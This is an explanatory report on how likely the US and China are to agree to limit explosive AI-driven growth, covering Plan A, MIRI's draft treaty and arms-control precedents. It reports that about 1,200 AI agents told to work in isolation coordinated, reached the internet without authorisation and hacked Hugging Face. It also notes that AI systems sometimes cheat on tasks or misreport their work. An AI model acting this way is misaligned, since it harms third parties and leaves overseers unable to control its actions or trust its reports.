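# How likely are the major powers to agree to limit explosive, military-relevant growth from AI?

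## What is explosive growth from AI, and why would it matter militarily?

Explosive growth means that output or capability doubles in about a year or less. No large economy has ever grown that fast. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*).

Some economists and researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could break this pattern. A shortage of labour has always held production back, because a country can build machines quickly but cannot manufacture the people who run them. AI that does human work would lift that limit, because its owner could add labour by buying more chips and robots.

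Two processes might drive growth far above anything on record. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI, so capability rises rapidly. In an industrial explosion, AI and robots build more factories, chips and robots, so physical output rises. An intelligence explosion could begin inside existing data centres, while an industrial explosion would take longer to start because it needs steel, land and electricity. Either could give the first country to achieve it a large military lead, which is why governments might one day want to limit such growth by agreement.

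### AI that improves AI

A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. They propose changes to training methods, write code, run experiments on large stocks of chips and keep what works. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes what would happen if AI systems took over this work. The team includes researchers from two such companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics.

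Once a system matches an expert researcher, the company can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer already has enough compute (the computing power, mostly chips in large data centres, used to train and run AI) for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if such systems need about as much compute to run as today's. These copies then build a better system to do the next round of research, so each round enlarges or improves the workforce for the next. Software makes this cycle fast because a company can switch its research to a new model almost at once, whereas a new generation of chips takes years to design and build.

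This cycle does not necessarily accelerate, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a bigger workforce may only just keep pace with the growing difficulty. Economists express this balance as *r*, the returns to research effort after full automation. Progress gradually slows if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

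That calculation assumes that AI already does all of the research and that nothing else slows progress. Experiments use compute, so if better models require ever larger experiments, a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration no matter how many automated researchers a company has. Training time could also slow progress, since a frontier model can take three months or more to train, and some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. Compute is probably the most important of these constraints, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed.

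### Machines that build machines

The industrial version of the loop starts from a shortage of workers. A country that doubled its factories today would have nobody to staff the new ones, so countries consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if machines could staff the factories.

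His argument begins with AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Such a system could also steer industrial robots, which have long had the strength and precision for factory work but lacked the sight and judgement. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Factories would therefore build robots, the robots would build and run more factories, and the speed of growth would depend on how quickly the whole set of machines could copy itself.

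Binder estimated that speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods and no new technology could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. If it reinvested only half of its output and gave the rest to consumers, its output would double every 20 months.

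The headline figure of yearly doubling applies to a machine economy that has already been built. Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the build-out, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

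### From output to arms

War planners funded the economist Wassily Leontief's early input-output tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder argues that a country with an automated economy could make more shells, drones and other arms than its rivals. Machines would run its weapons factories and do more and more of the work of soldiers, so even a state with a small population could field a large force.

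Weapons would also get better. A state with millions of automated researchers could set some of them to work on sensors, missiles or submarine detection, and Chan and colleagues warn that this might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes the claim that twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. This is too strong as a general rule. The United States has about eight times Britain's output, which is three doublings, so the rule would put British technology 90 years behind, and it plainly is not. The claim is more plausible for a country that pulled ahead through better technology than for one that started out bigger.

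Cyber operations and intelligence work depend least on factories. With chips it already owns, a country can run more copies of a capable model to search more software for weaknesses, break into more networks and read more intercepted messages. There is already some evidence of this capability. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each told to complete a security test in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues cite the episode chiefly as a failure of control, but it also suggests what such agents might do under orders. According to Binder, the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of current models' hacking abilities. The same abilities help defenders, and cyber defence may keep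 up with attack.

In a hypothetical example, countries A, B and C start with economies of equal size. A grows by 3% a year, and B doubles every year. C doesn't grow in the first year, then doubles every year after that.

| After year | A (3% a year) | B (doubles yearly) | C (doubles yearly, one year late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 8 | 4 |
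| 4 | 1.13 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 32 | 16 |

After five years, A's output is about 1.16 and B's is 32. If B spends 3% of its output on its armed forces, as many countries do in peacetime, its military budget is 0.96. To match that, A would have to spend over four fifths of its output, leaving little for civilian consumption and investment.

Losing a year matters much more when growth is fast. If A had stood still for a year, it would have ended at 1.13, about 3% lower, and few people would notice. C lost one year and has half of B's output. As long as both keep doubling, C will always have half, while the absolute gap between them doubles every year. A two-year delay would leave C with a quarter. Old stockpiles also offer little protection, since B's output in the fifth year alone exceeds the sum of all the earlier figures in its column.

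Real countries would not follow the table so neatly, especially in the slow early years of a build-out. A state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike may also deter a much larger enemy. It would lose that protection only if the enemy also used its growth to develop ways to find or intercept the state's missiles. The arithmetic shows how fast an economic lead could open up, but it is less certain how much of that lead a country could turn into power over a nuclear-armed rival.

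### Will it happen?

The present debate goes back largely to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which compares the steady growth of the past 150 years with a much longer record. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas produced more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because output could pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas in place of people.

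Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and he thought stagnation plausible too. He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which doubles output in two to three years, so the probabilities from this literature are for slower growth than a yearly doubling. In the most thorough survey he could find, all the economists thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. But Davidson gave the survey limited weight because it did not mention advanced AI or ask about extreme outcomes.

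Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, went through the arguments one by one and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report a tentative 30% from Davidson. Their main argument comes from standard growth theory. Suppose that output is

Y = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (including machine workers) and β measures how strongly output responds to more machines. Investment raises both A and K. Data for the US economy suggest that research adds about 0.32 to the returns from reinvestment, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Growth then accelerates whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1, that is, whenever β is above 0.68. If twice as many machines and machine workers produce twice as much, β is 1, and the condition holds easily.

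A second calculation leaves out new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware able to do one person's work might cost about $15,000, based on a rough figure for the amount of computation in a human brain. At that price, an economy that saves a fifth of its income could grow by more than 30% a year. But nobody knows the brain figure well, and with an estimate ten times higher, which is also defensible, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

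The most common objection is that bottlenecks could limit growth. If some essential task still needs people, having plenty of everything else may not help much. Erdil and Besiroglu modelled a case in which a tenth of tasks resist automation and found that output could still rise a hundredfold. But that figure assumes almost unlimited machine labour on the other tasks. If AI raised the input to those tasks only ninefold, output could rise about tenfold at most, and a rise spread over several decades would not count as explosive. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. That is a good reply if people can retrain and move quickly. He also accepts that cheap oil would run out, and that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one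 to double.

Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, acknowledges that most economists remain unpersuaded and expect a few percentage points of extra growth at best, citing work by Daron Acemoglu. Much of this disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Binder objects that a well-known estimate of a 1% gain in US output over ten years in effect assumes AI stays at its 2023 level. His own result assumes AI that can already do everything, so it does not show when or whether such AI will arrive.

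The most useful new evidence on that point comes from AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 by late August. These figures are self-reported, and spending on agents doesn't measure what they accomplish. Chan and colleagues also point out that current systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

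*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is to sustaining itself. In its model, progress keeps accelerating without more people or compute only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents came into use is about 9%, which would mean that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, although the effect has lately been getting stronger. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, called the calibration very loose. They listed many ways in which an acceleration might stall, but could not rule out a rapid and extended one.

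Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress could speed up in programming and mathematics while factories changed little. That would be an awkward middle case for a defence ministry, with cyber capability rising rapidly but no explosive industrial growth.

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because extra agents and compute bring more repetition and waste. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The group's November 2026 update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*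 (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The record of the past year makes an intelligence explosion a serious possibility within this decade. There is much less evidence about an industrial explosion, since today's robots are still doing tasks such as folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

Governments might also prevent explosive growth on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block it. Because the economic and military rewards of AI are so large, they expected AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control, where states coordinate imperfectly, more than the regulation of nuclear power. Better software and cheaper chips would make a ban harder to enforce each year. They also cited Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of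 machinery. Smugglers defeated the policy, and Parliament dropped it by the 1840s.

Two points weaken this verdict as a guide to an agreement between great powers. First, Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that AI is easier to regulate because it needs large data centres, and that big, visible failures might frighten people into action. Second, they were asking whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. A deal that slowed growth for five or ten years would be a smaller achievement, and they accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects.

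### Restraint by one country alone

A government that feared explosive growth could forbid it at home, but Binder objects that its rivals might not. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base, and vice versa. Even if both held back, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the necessary robots and AI. Binder also discussed with Forethought why competition makes restraint on growth unstable.

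A country that holds back might be outgrown, but this isn't certain. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought concluded that a leading AI power probably could leave everyone else behind, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies, and the United States has about a quarter. The leader would also have to stop its own companies from selling abroad and keep out spies and hackers, while competitors reverse-engineered any robots they could buy. A country that had paused could copy much of what the leader discovered, but copying takes time, and the table above shows how much a delay of a year or two might matter.

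The leading country also has reasons to worry. Chan and colleagues note that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action, and such shifts in power also make agreements hard to keep. What one government can safely do about explosive growth therefore depends on what the others do. Even the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, would let economies double every year, and it relies on both governments accepting the same limit.

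## What would count as an agreement to limit it?

The United States and China could agree about AI without slowing it down. On 2 September 2026, every country in the G20, a group of large economies that includes both, endorsed non-binding guidelines called the Carolina Principles. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the guidelines call for separate rules in each sector and discourage creating new bodies to regulate AI. Anyone who forecast in January that the major powers would "reach an agreement on AI" in 2026 could claim to have been right, even though neither country gave up any growth.

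A probability therefore means little until the forecaster names the event. The possible outcomes form a rough ladder.

| Rung | Outcome | What the two governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks | Meet regularly about AI |
| 2 | Incident channel | Warn each other quickly when an AI system causes or threatens harm |
| 3 | Rules on use | Promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as firing weapons without human control |
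| 4 | Shared testing standards | Test AI models for the same dangers in the same way |
| 5 | Declared limits | Promise to cap, slow or pause growth, with no way to check |
| 6 | Verified limits | Accept a limit and let each other check it |
| 7 | Lasting verified limits | Keep a verified limit for at least five years |

Only rungs 5, 6 and 7 count as agreements to limit growth. On the four lower rungs, a government could keep every promise and still build AI and factories as fast as it could. A rule that a person must approve each missile launch does not slow a robot factory. Shared tests might delay a model by a few weeks, but once the model passed, its developer could start training a bigger one. Tests would limit growth only if both governments agreed to shelve any model that failed.

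The lower rungs are easier to reach. The US and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and their September 2026 summit led to plans for further talks and an incident channel. But even rung 3 is difficult for them. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on human oversight of AI weapons at a meeting of 85 countries in Spain in February 2026.

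Some advocates hope that governments will climb the ladder step by step. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical path from a joint declaration, through secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, to binding limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants no one to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until it is safe to do so. Success on a low rung is weak evidence that governments will reach rung 5, because talks and hotlines require them to give up very little, while a limit requires them to give up growth.

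A stricter kind of limit can't be more likely than a looser one, since every lasting verified limit is also a verified limit, and every verified limit is also a declared one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a limit of any kind, expects half of such limits to include verification, and expects half of the verified ones to last five years. The chance of a verified limit is then 15%, and the chance of a lasting verified one is about 8%. Two forecasters who give 30% and 8% may therefore expect the same events but define an agreement differently.

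Requiring an agreement to last five years is arbitrary, but it separates some real cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the Plan A proposal, notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

### What governments could limit

A government could limit how many arithmetic steps, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, developers use in each training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settle for limiting FLOP, which are fairly easy to count. A fixed maximum becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate,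 in a little over two years, a run at the maximum could produce a model as capable as one that takes ten times as much compute to train today. A limit on training also doesn't restrict how many copies of its existing models a country can run.

A limit on total compute would restrict the number of copies too. Governments could cap the number of AI chips in each country or the number that factories make each year. Since AI research and AI-run factories need the same chips, either cap would slow both an intelligence explosion and an industrial one. It would also hold back harmless uses, such as medical research, unless governments exempted them.

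Limits on automated AI research more directly target the loop in which AI improves AI. A government could ban certain research or ration the chips available for it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested a form of rationing in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Companies would have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research and development. A complete ban is harder to define. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be fuzzy, and that a ban strong enough to slow AI tenfold would require massive surveillance.

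Governments could also limit output itself. In practice they would cap the machines that produce the growth, since they can't order an economy to stop at a certain size. According to the LessWrong review, this would probably be the hardest part of any deal to negotiate. The two sides would have to agree on what a robot is and how many each country may have. A cap in proportion to population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a cap based on the number each country already owns.

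### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A on 9 July 2026, after showing it to Axios. Axios's *First look* (2026) summarised it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is written as a story that runs from the present to that year, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and its authors give it or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

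In his interview, Kokotajlo described four principles:

- Buy time. Both countries prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, so AI improves each year at something closer to its historical pace.
- Make research transparent. Companies publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, though conversations with customers stay private.
- Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so no single project gains an overwhelming lead.
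- Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the two countries lose the data centres they have built since it began.

The ban on intelligence explosions works by capping AI capability. According to Astral Codex Ten, both countries would raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount. Companies would train their models in data centres that the other country's inspectors could audit. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising the cap when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to study how to make stronger ones safe.

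Kokotajlo described a separate limit for the economy, which could double at most once a year. Governments would enforce the limit by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits for compute, so that chips went to whoever valued them most. The LessWrong review quotes a passage of the story that extends the permits to robots and lets production of both chips and robots quadruple each year. In 2032 the United States is allowed 80 million robots and the computing power of 5 billion H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip). A permit for one robot costs about $200,000, nearly seven times the $30,000 that Binder assumed for a robot itself.

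A forecaster would need to know whether the limit was fourfold growth or one doubling a year. The fourfold figure covers the production of machines, and total output rises more slowly. In the story, American output grows by 80% to 85% a year, which doubles it in 13 or 14 months. Plan A would therefore prevent an intelligence explosion but allow an industrial one at close to the maximum speed it treats as manageable.

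The proposed deal still counts as an agreement to limit growth, because neither country could outgrow the other by exceeding the agreed ceiling. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the United States growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have risen ninefold. To prevent this, each country would confine its AI-driven industry to special economic zones that the other could monitor.

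A long slowdown creates a danger because both countries would keep adding chips. If the deal failed after several years, they would restart the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. One remedy is for each side to hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Another is to build those centres in third countries, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Either arrangement would reduce the reward for breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking the deal to gain a lead before others can respond.

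Plan A says much less about how the two governments would decide what to prohibit. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that neither government would put its economy at its rival's mercy without first knowing how they would settle such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but leaving the prohibitions to bargaining makes "Will Plan A happen?" a poor forecasting question, because two governments could claim to be following the plan while disagreeing about most of what it forbids.

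It's also unclear when an agreement would count as having happened. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the world resumes training only after long negotiations. The pause during those negotiations would be the first real limit, and it might begin long before anyone signed a final text.

### The MIRI draft

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is stricter and much more exact. It would stop the growth of general AI capability almost entirely, possibly for decades.

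| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but below these bans | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Government must declare it within 120 days and allow monitoring |

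Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the main ban's limit of 10^24, so an owner could not easily break that ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. People could still run models that already existed.

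Because better methods would gradually weaken these limits, Article VIII also restricts research. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Under Article VI, the two governments could also cap how many AI chips factories make each year, so that neither stockpiles enough to break out of the agreement.

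The MIRI draft does not limit industrial output. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the treaty, confirms that the research rules do not restrict industrial automation. If existing models could run factories and robots when the treaty began, an industrial explosion could legally go ahead, at least until it ran short of chips. The draft would therefore do much more than Plan A to limit improvements in AI, but possibly less to limit a rapid build-up of robots and arms.

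Under Article XI, a government that suspects a violation can demand an explanation, which the suspected country must give within five days. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, may then order more monitoring, require a country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

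Article XII offers a way round that veto. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules may take what the draft calls protective actions. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before it turns to cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. The other members promise not to retaliate against measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards. This might work against a small country, but between two nuclear powers, a promise not to retaliate against an air strike on a data centre would be very hard to believe.

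Article XV allows a country to leave with 12 months' notice, but the country must first hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. None of the fifteen articles specifies how the treaty would enter into force, such as how many countries must ratify it.

### A question with a definite answer

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event occurred. The criteria below cover any outcome on rung 5 or above.

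Will a growth-limiting agreement between the United States and China take effect between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035? To count, the agreement must be accepted by both governments, though other countries may join. It must set a numerical maximum or a complete ban on at least one of these: compute in a training run; the number or yearly production of AI chips; compute for automated AI research; or the number or output of AI-run robots and factories. It must apply to companies and government agencies in both countries, and it must forbid something that at least one of them has already done or has publicly planned to do within two years. A treaty must be in force under its own terms. For any other agreement, both governments must have issued the laws or orders that make developers comply. Both must have published the limit or confirmed it officially. Signatures alone do not count. Separate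 national limits count if both governments have publicly made their own limit conditional on the other's. A secret deal counts if it took effect by the deadline and both governments confirm it by 31 December 2037. Restraint without an exchange of promises does not count, even if growth slows. The agreement need not include verification and may last any length of time.

Plan A would meet these criteria if both governments ordered a mutual pause in training while they negotiated. The MIRI draft would meet them once it was in force. Slightly different wording could change the answer.

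Whether an agreement counts should depend partly on who has to join it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia and Brazil among the founders of a new body that China had proposed, but not the United States. If a limit adopted by any 20 countries were enough, a group like this could make the question resolve yes without restraining the American companies that lead the field. If every major chip-making territory had to sign, the question could resolve no even if the deal worked. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China would be unlikely to accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

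A deadline at the end of 2028 would make a yes much less likely. In Plan A's story, an American president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, and the cap on robots starts in 2032. Negotiations can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it entered into force only in 1994. Whether a question about START I with a deadline at the end of 1992 resolved yes would have depended on whether it required the treaty to be signed or in force.

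Whether a deal counts as an agreement could depend on the size and type of limit the question requires. If the question required a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, Plan A would not count, because it lets companies train systems as able as the best human experts. Plan A would also not count if output had to grow by less than 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The MIRI draft would not count if the question required a cap on robots. But without the rule that a limit must forbid something real, two governments could meet the definition by agreeing on a maximum far above anything their companies planned to build.

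Requiring verification would move the question up to rung 6 and make a yes less likely. How much less likely would depend on whether each side could check the other's data centres. Requiring five years of compliance would move the question to rung 7 and mean setting a later deadline, since a deal that took effect in 2033 could not have lasted five years by the end of 2035.

Tacit deals are the hardest to judge. Two countries might each hold back for fear that the other would sabotage its data centres, and growth might then slow without any communication between them. Counting such restraint as an agreement would raise the probability, but a chip shortage or a run of failed experiments could look much the same from outside. Secret deals matter less, because a limit on large companies would be difficult to hide from their staff for long. Excluding matching national laws would be a more serious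 mistake. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, and a definition limited to signed treaties could exclude that approach.

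## How often have rival powers limited a technology that gave them an advantage?

Rival powers seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. That is less than one a year worldwide, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count is generous, since it includes demilitarised zones and treaties that winners forced on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

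Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) found puzzling because both sides could save money by agreeing to arm less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* examines three periods of rivalry: Iraq and the United States after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and in all three, fear of what inspectors might learn helped prevent deals.

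A forecaster can get a starting probability from history by calculating the base rate, which is how often an outcome happened in comparable past cases. These cases are called the reference class, and choosing a different one can make the base rate several times higher or lower.

### The record since 1912

The table covers 19 attempts by major powers to limit an important weapon, including three that never reached real negotiations. The "Years" column gives the time from the first serious proposal to entry into force. For failed attempts, the bracketed number is how many years the proposal lasted, counted to 2026 if nobody has formally dropped it.

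| Attempt and year of proposal | Main parties | Limit | Years | How checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday, 1912 | Britain, Germany | Pause in building battleships | (2) | No plan | Never negotiated; war began in 1914 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1921 | US, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Tonnage of large warships | 2 | Spies, press reports | Held 13 years; Japan withdrew |
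| World Disarmament Conference, 1932 | About 60 countries | Armies, air forces, other arms | (2) | Inspections, which Britain resisted | Talks collapsed in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | US, Soviet Union | All nuclear weapons | (2) | International ownership and inspection | Talks deadlocked by 1948 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1955 | US, Soviet Union, Britain | Nuclear tests, except underground | 8 | Each side's own instruments | Still in force |
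| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 | US, Soviet Union, Britain, others | Spread of nuclear weapons | 11 | Inspections of civilian plants | Still in force; North Korea left in 2003 |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | US, Soviet Union | Long-range missiles and bombers | (3) | Inspections, which Moscow refused | Talks failed |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1967 | US, Soviet Union | Missile launchers; missile defences | 6 | Satellites | SALT I expired after 5 years; US left the ABM Treaty after 30 |
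| Biological Weapons Convention, 1968 | US, Soviet Union, Britain, others | Germ weapons | 7 | No inspections | Still in force; Moscow secretly broke it |
| SALT II, 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Missile launchers and bombers | (7) | Satellites | Signed in 1979; US never ratified it |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978 | US, Soviet Union | Weapons that attack satellites | (11) | Never settled | Three rounds of talks failed |
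| INF Treaty, 1981 | US, Soviet Union | Medium-range land-based missiles | 7 | Inspections, satellites | Held 31 years; US left, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1982 | US, Soviet Union | Long-range warheads and launchers | 13 | Inspections, satellites | Held 15 years; expired |
| START II, 1992 | US, Russia | Land-based missiles with several warheads | (10) | Inspections | Signed in 1993; never took effect |
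| Bomb material cut-off, 1993 | Nuclear powers | Production of uranium and plutonium for bombs | (33) | Never settled | Real negotiations never began |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1993 | US, Russia, China, others | All nuclear tests | (33) | Global sensors | Signed in 1996; US and China never ratified it |
| Moscow Treaty, 2001 | US, Russia | Deployed long-range warheads | 2 | No inspections of its own | Held 8 years; New START replaced it |
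| New START, 2009 | US, Russia | Deployed long-range warheads and launchers | 2 | Inspections, satellites | Held 15 years; expired in 2026 |
| Three-way nuclear limits, 2020 | US, Russia, China | All three arsenals | (6) | Never settled | China refused to negotiate |

Nine of the 19 attempts took effect, after a median wait of seven years. Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts for *Evolution of Treaties* and concluded that most treaties are "decades in the making", because officials work out definitions and checks long before a deal is politically possible. Governments might not have that long with AI. If output doubled every year, it would grow 128-fold in seven years. The three quickest deals took about two years each, but two of them built on earlier treaties between the same countries.

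The last column shows how long each treaty remained in force, which can be much longer than both sides obeyed it. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme behind a civilian front called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is slow to act on violations and keeps its own promises long after the other side has stopped. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of cheating in 2014 but didn't leave until 2019.

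Some of the limits achieved a lot. According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the American and Soviet stockpiles fell from peaks of about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each, although the end of the Cold War was responsible for much of the decline. But the two countries made no further cuts to their deployed weapons after 2018. New START allowed only one extension, which President Biden used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump called for a new treaty instead, and none was ready when New START lapsed in February 2026.

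### A limit on the main weapon of its day

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best precedent for a cap on an arms race. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning bigger battleships. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the government's budget. The United States had enough industry to outbuild both rivals, but Congress did not want to pay for the ships.

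Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships, finished or under construction, and build no new ones for ten years. The conference then limited each navy's total tonnage of battleships and other ships of that class.

| Country | Maximum tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
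| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and aircraft carriers had separate limits. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so Hughes knew that it would settle for 60%. Japan accepted 60%, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

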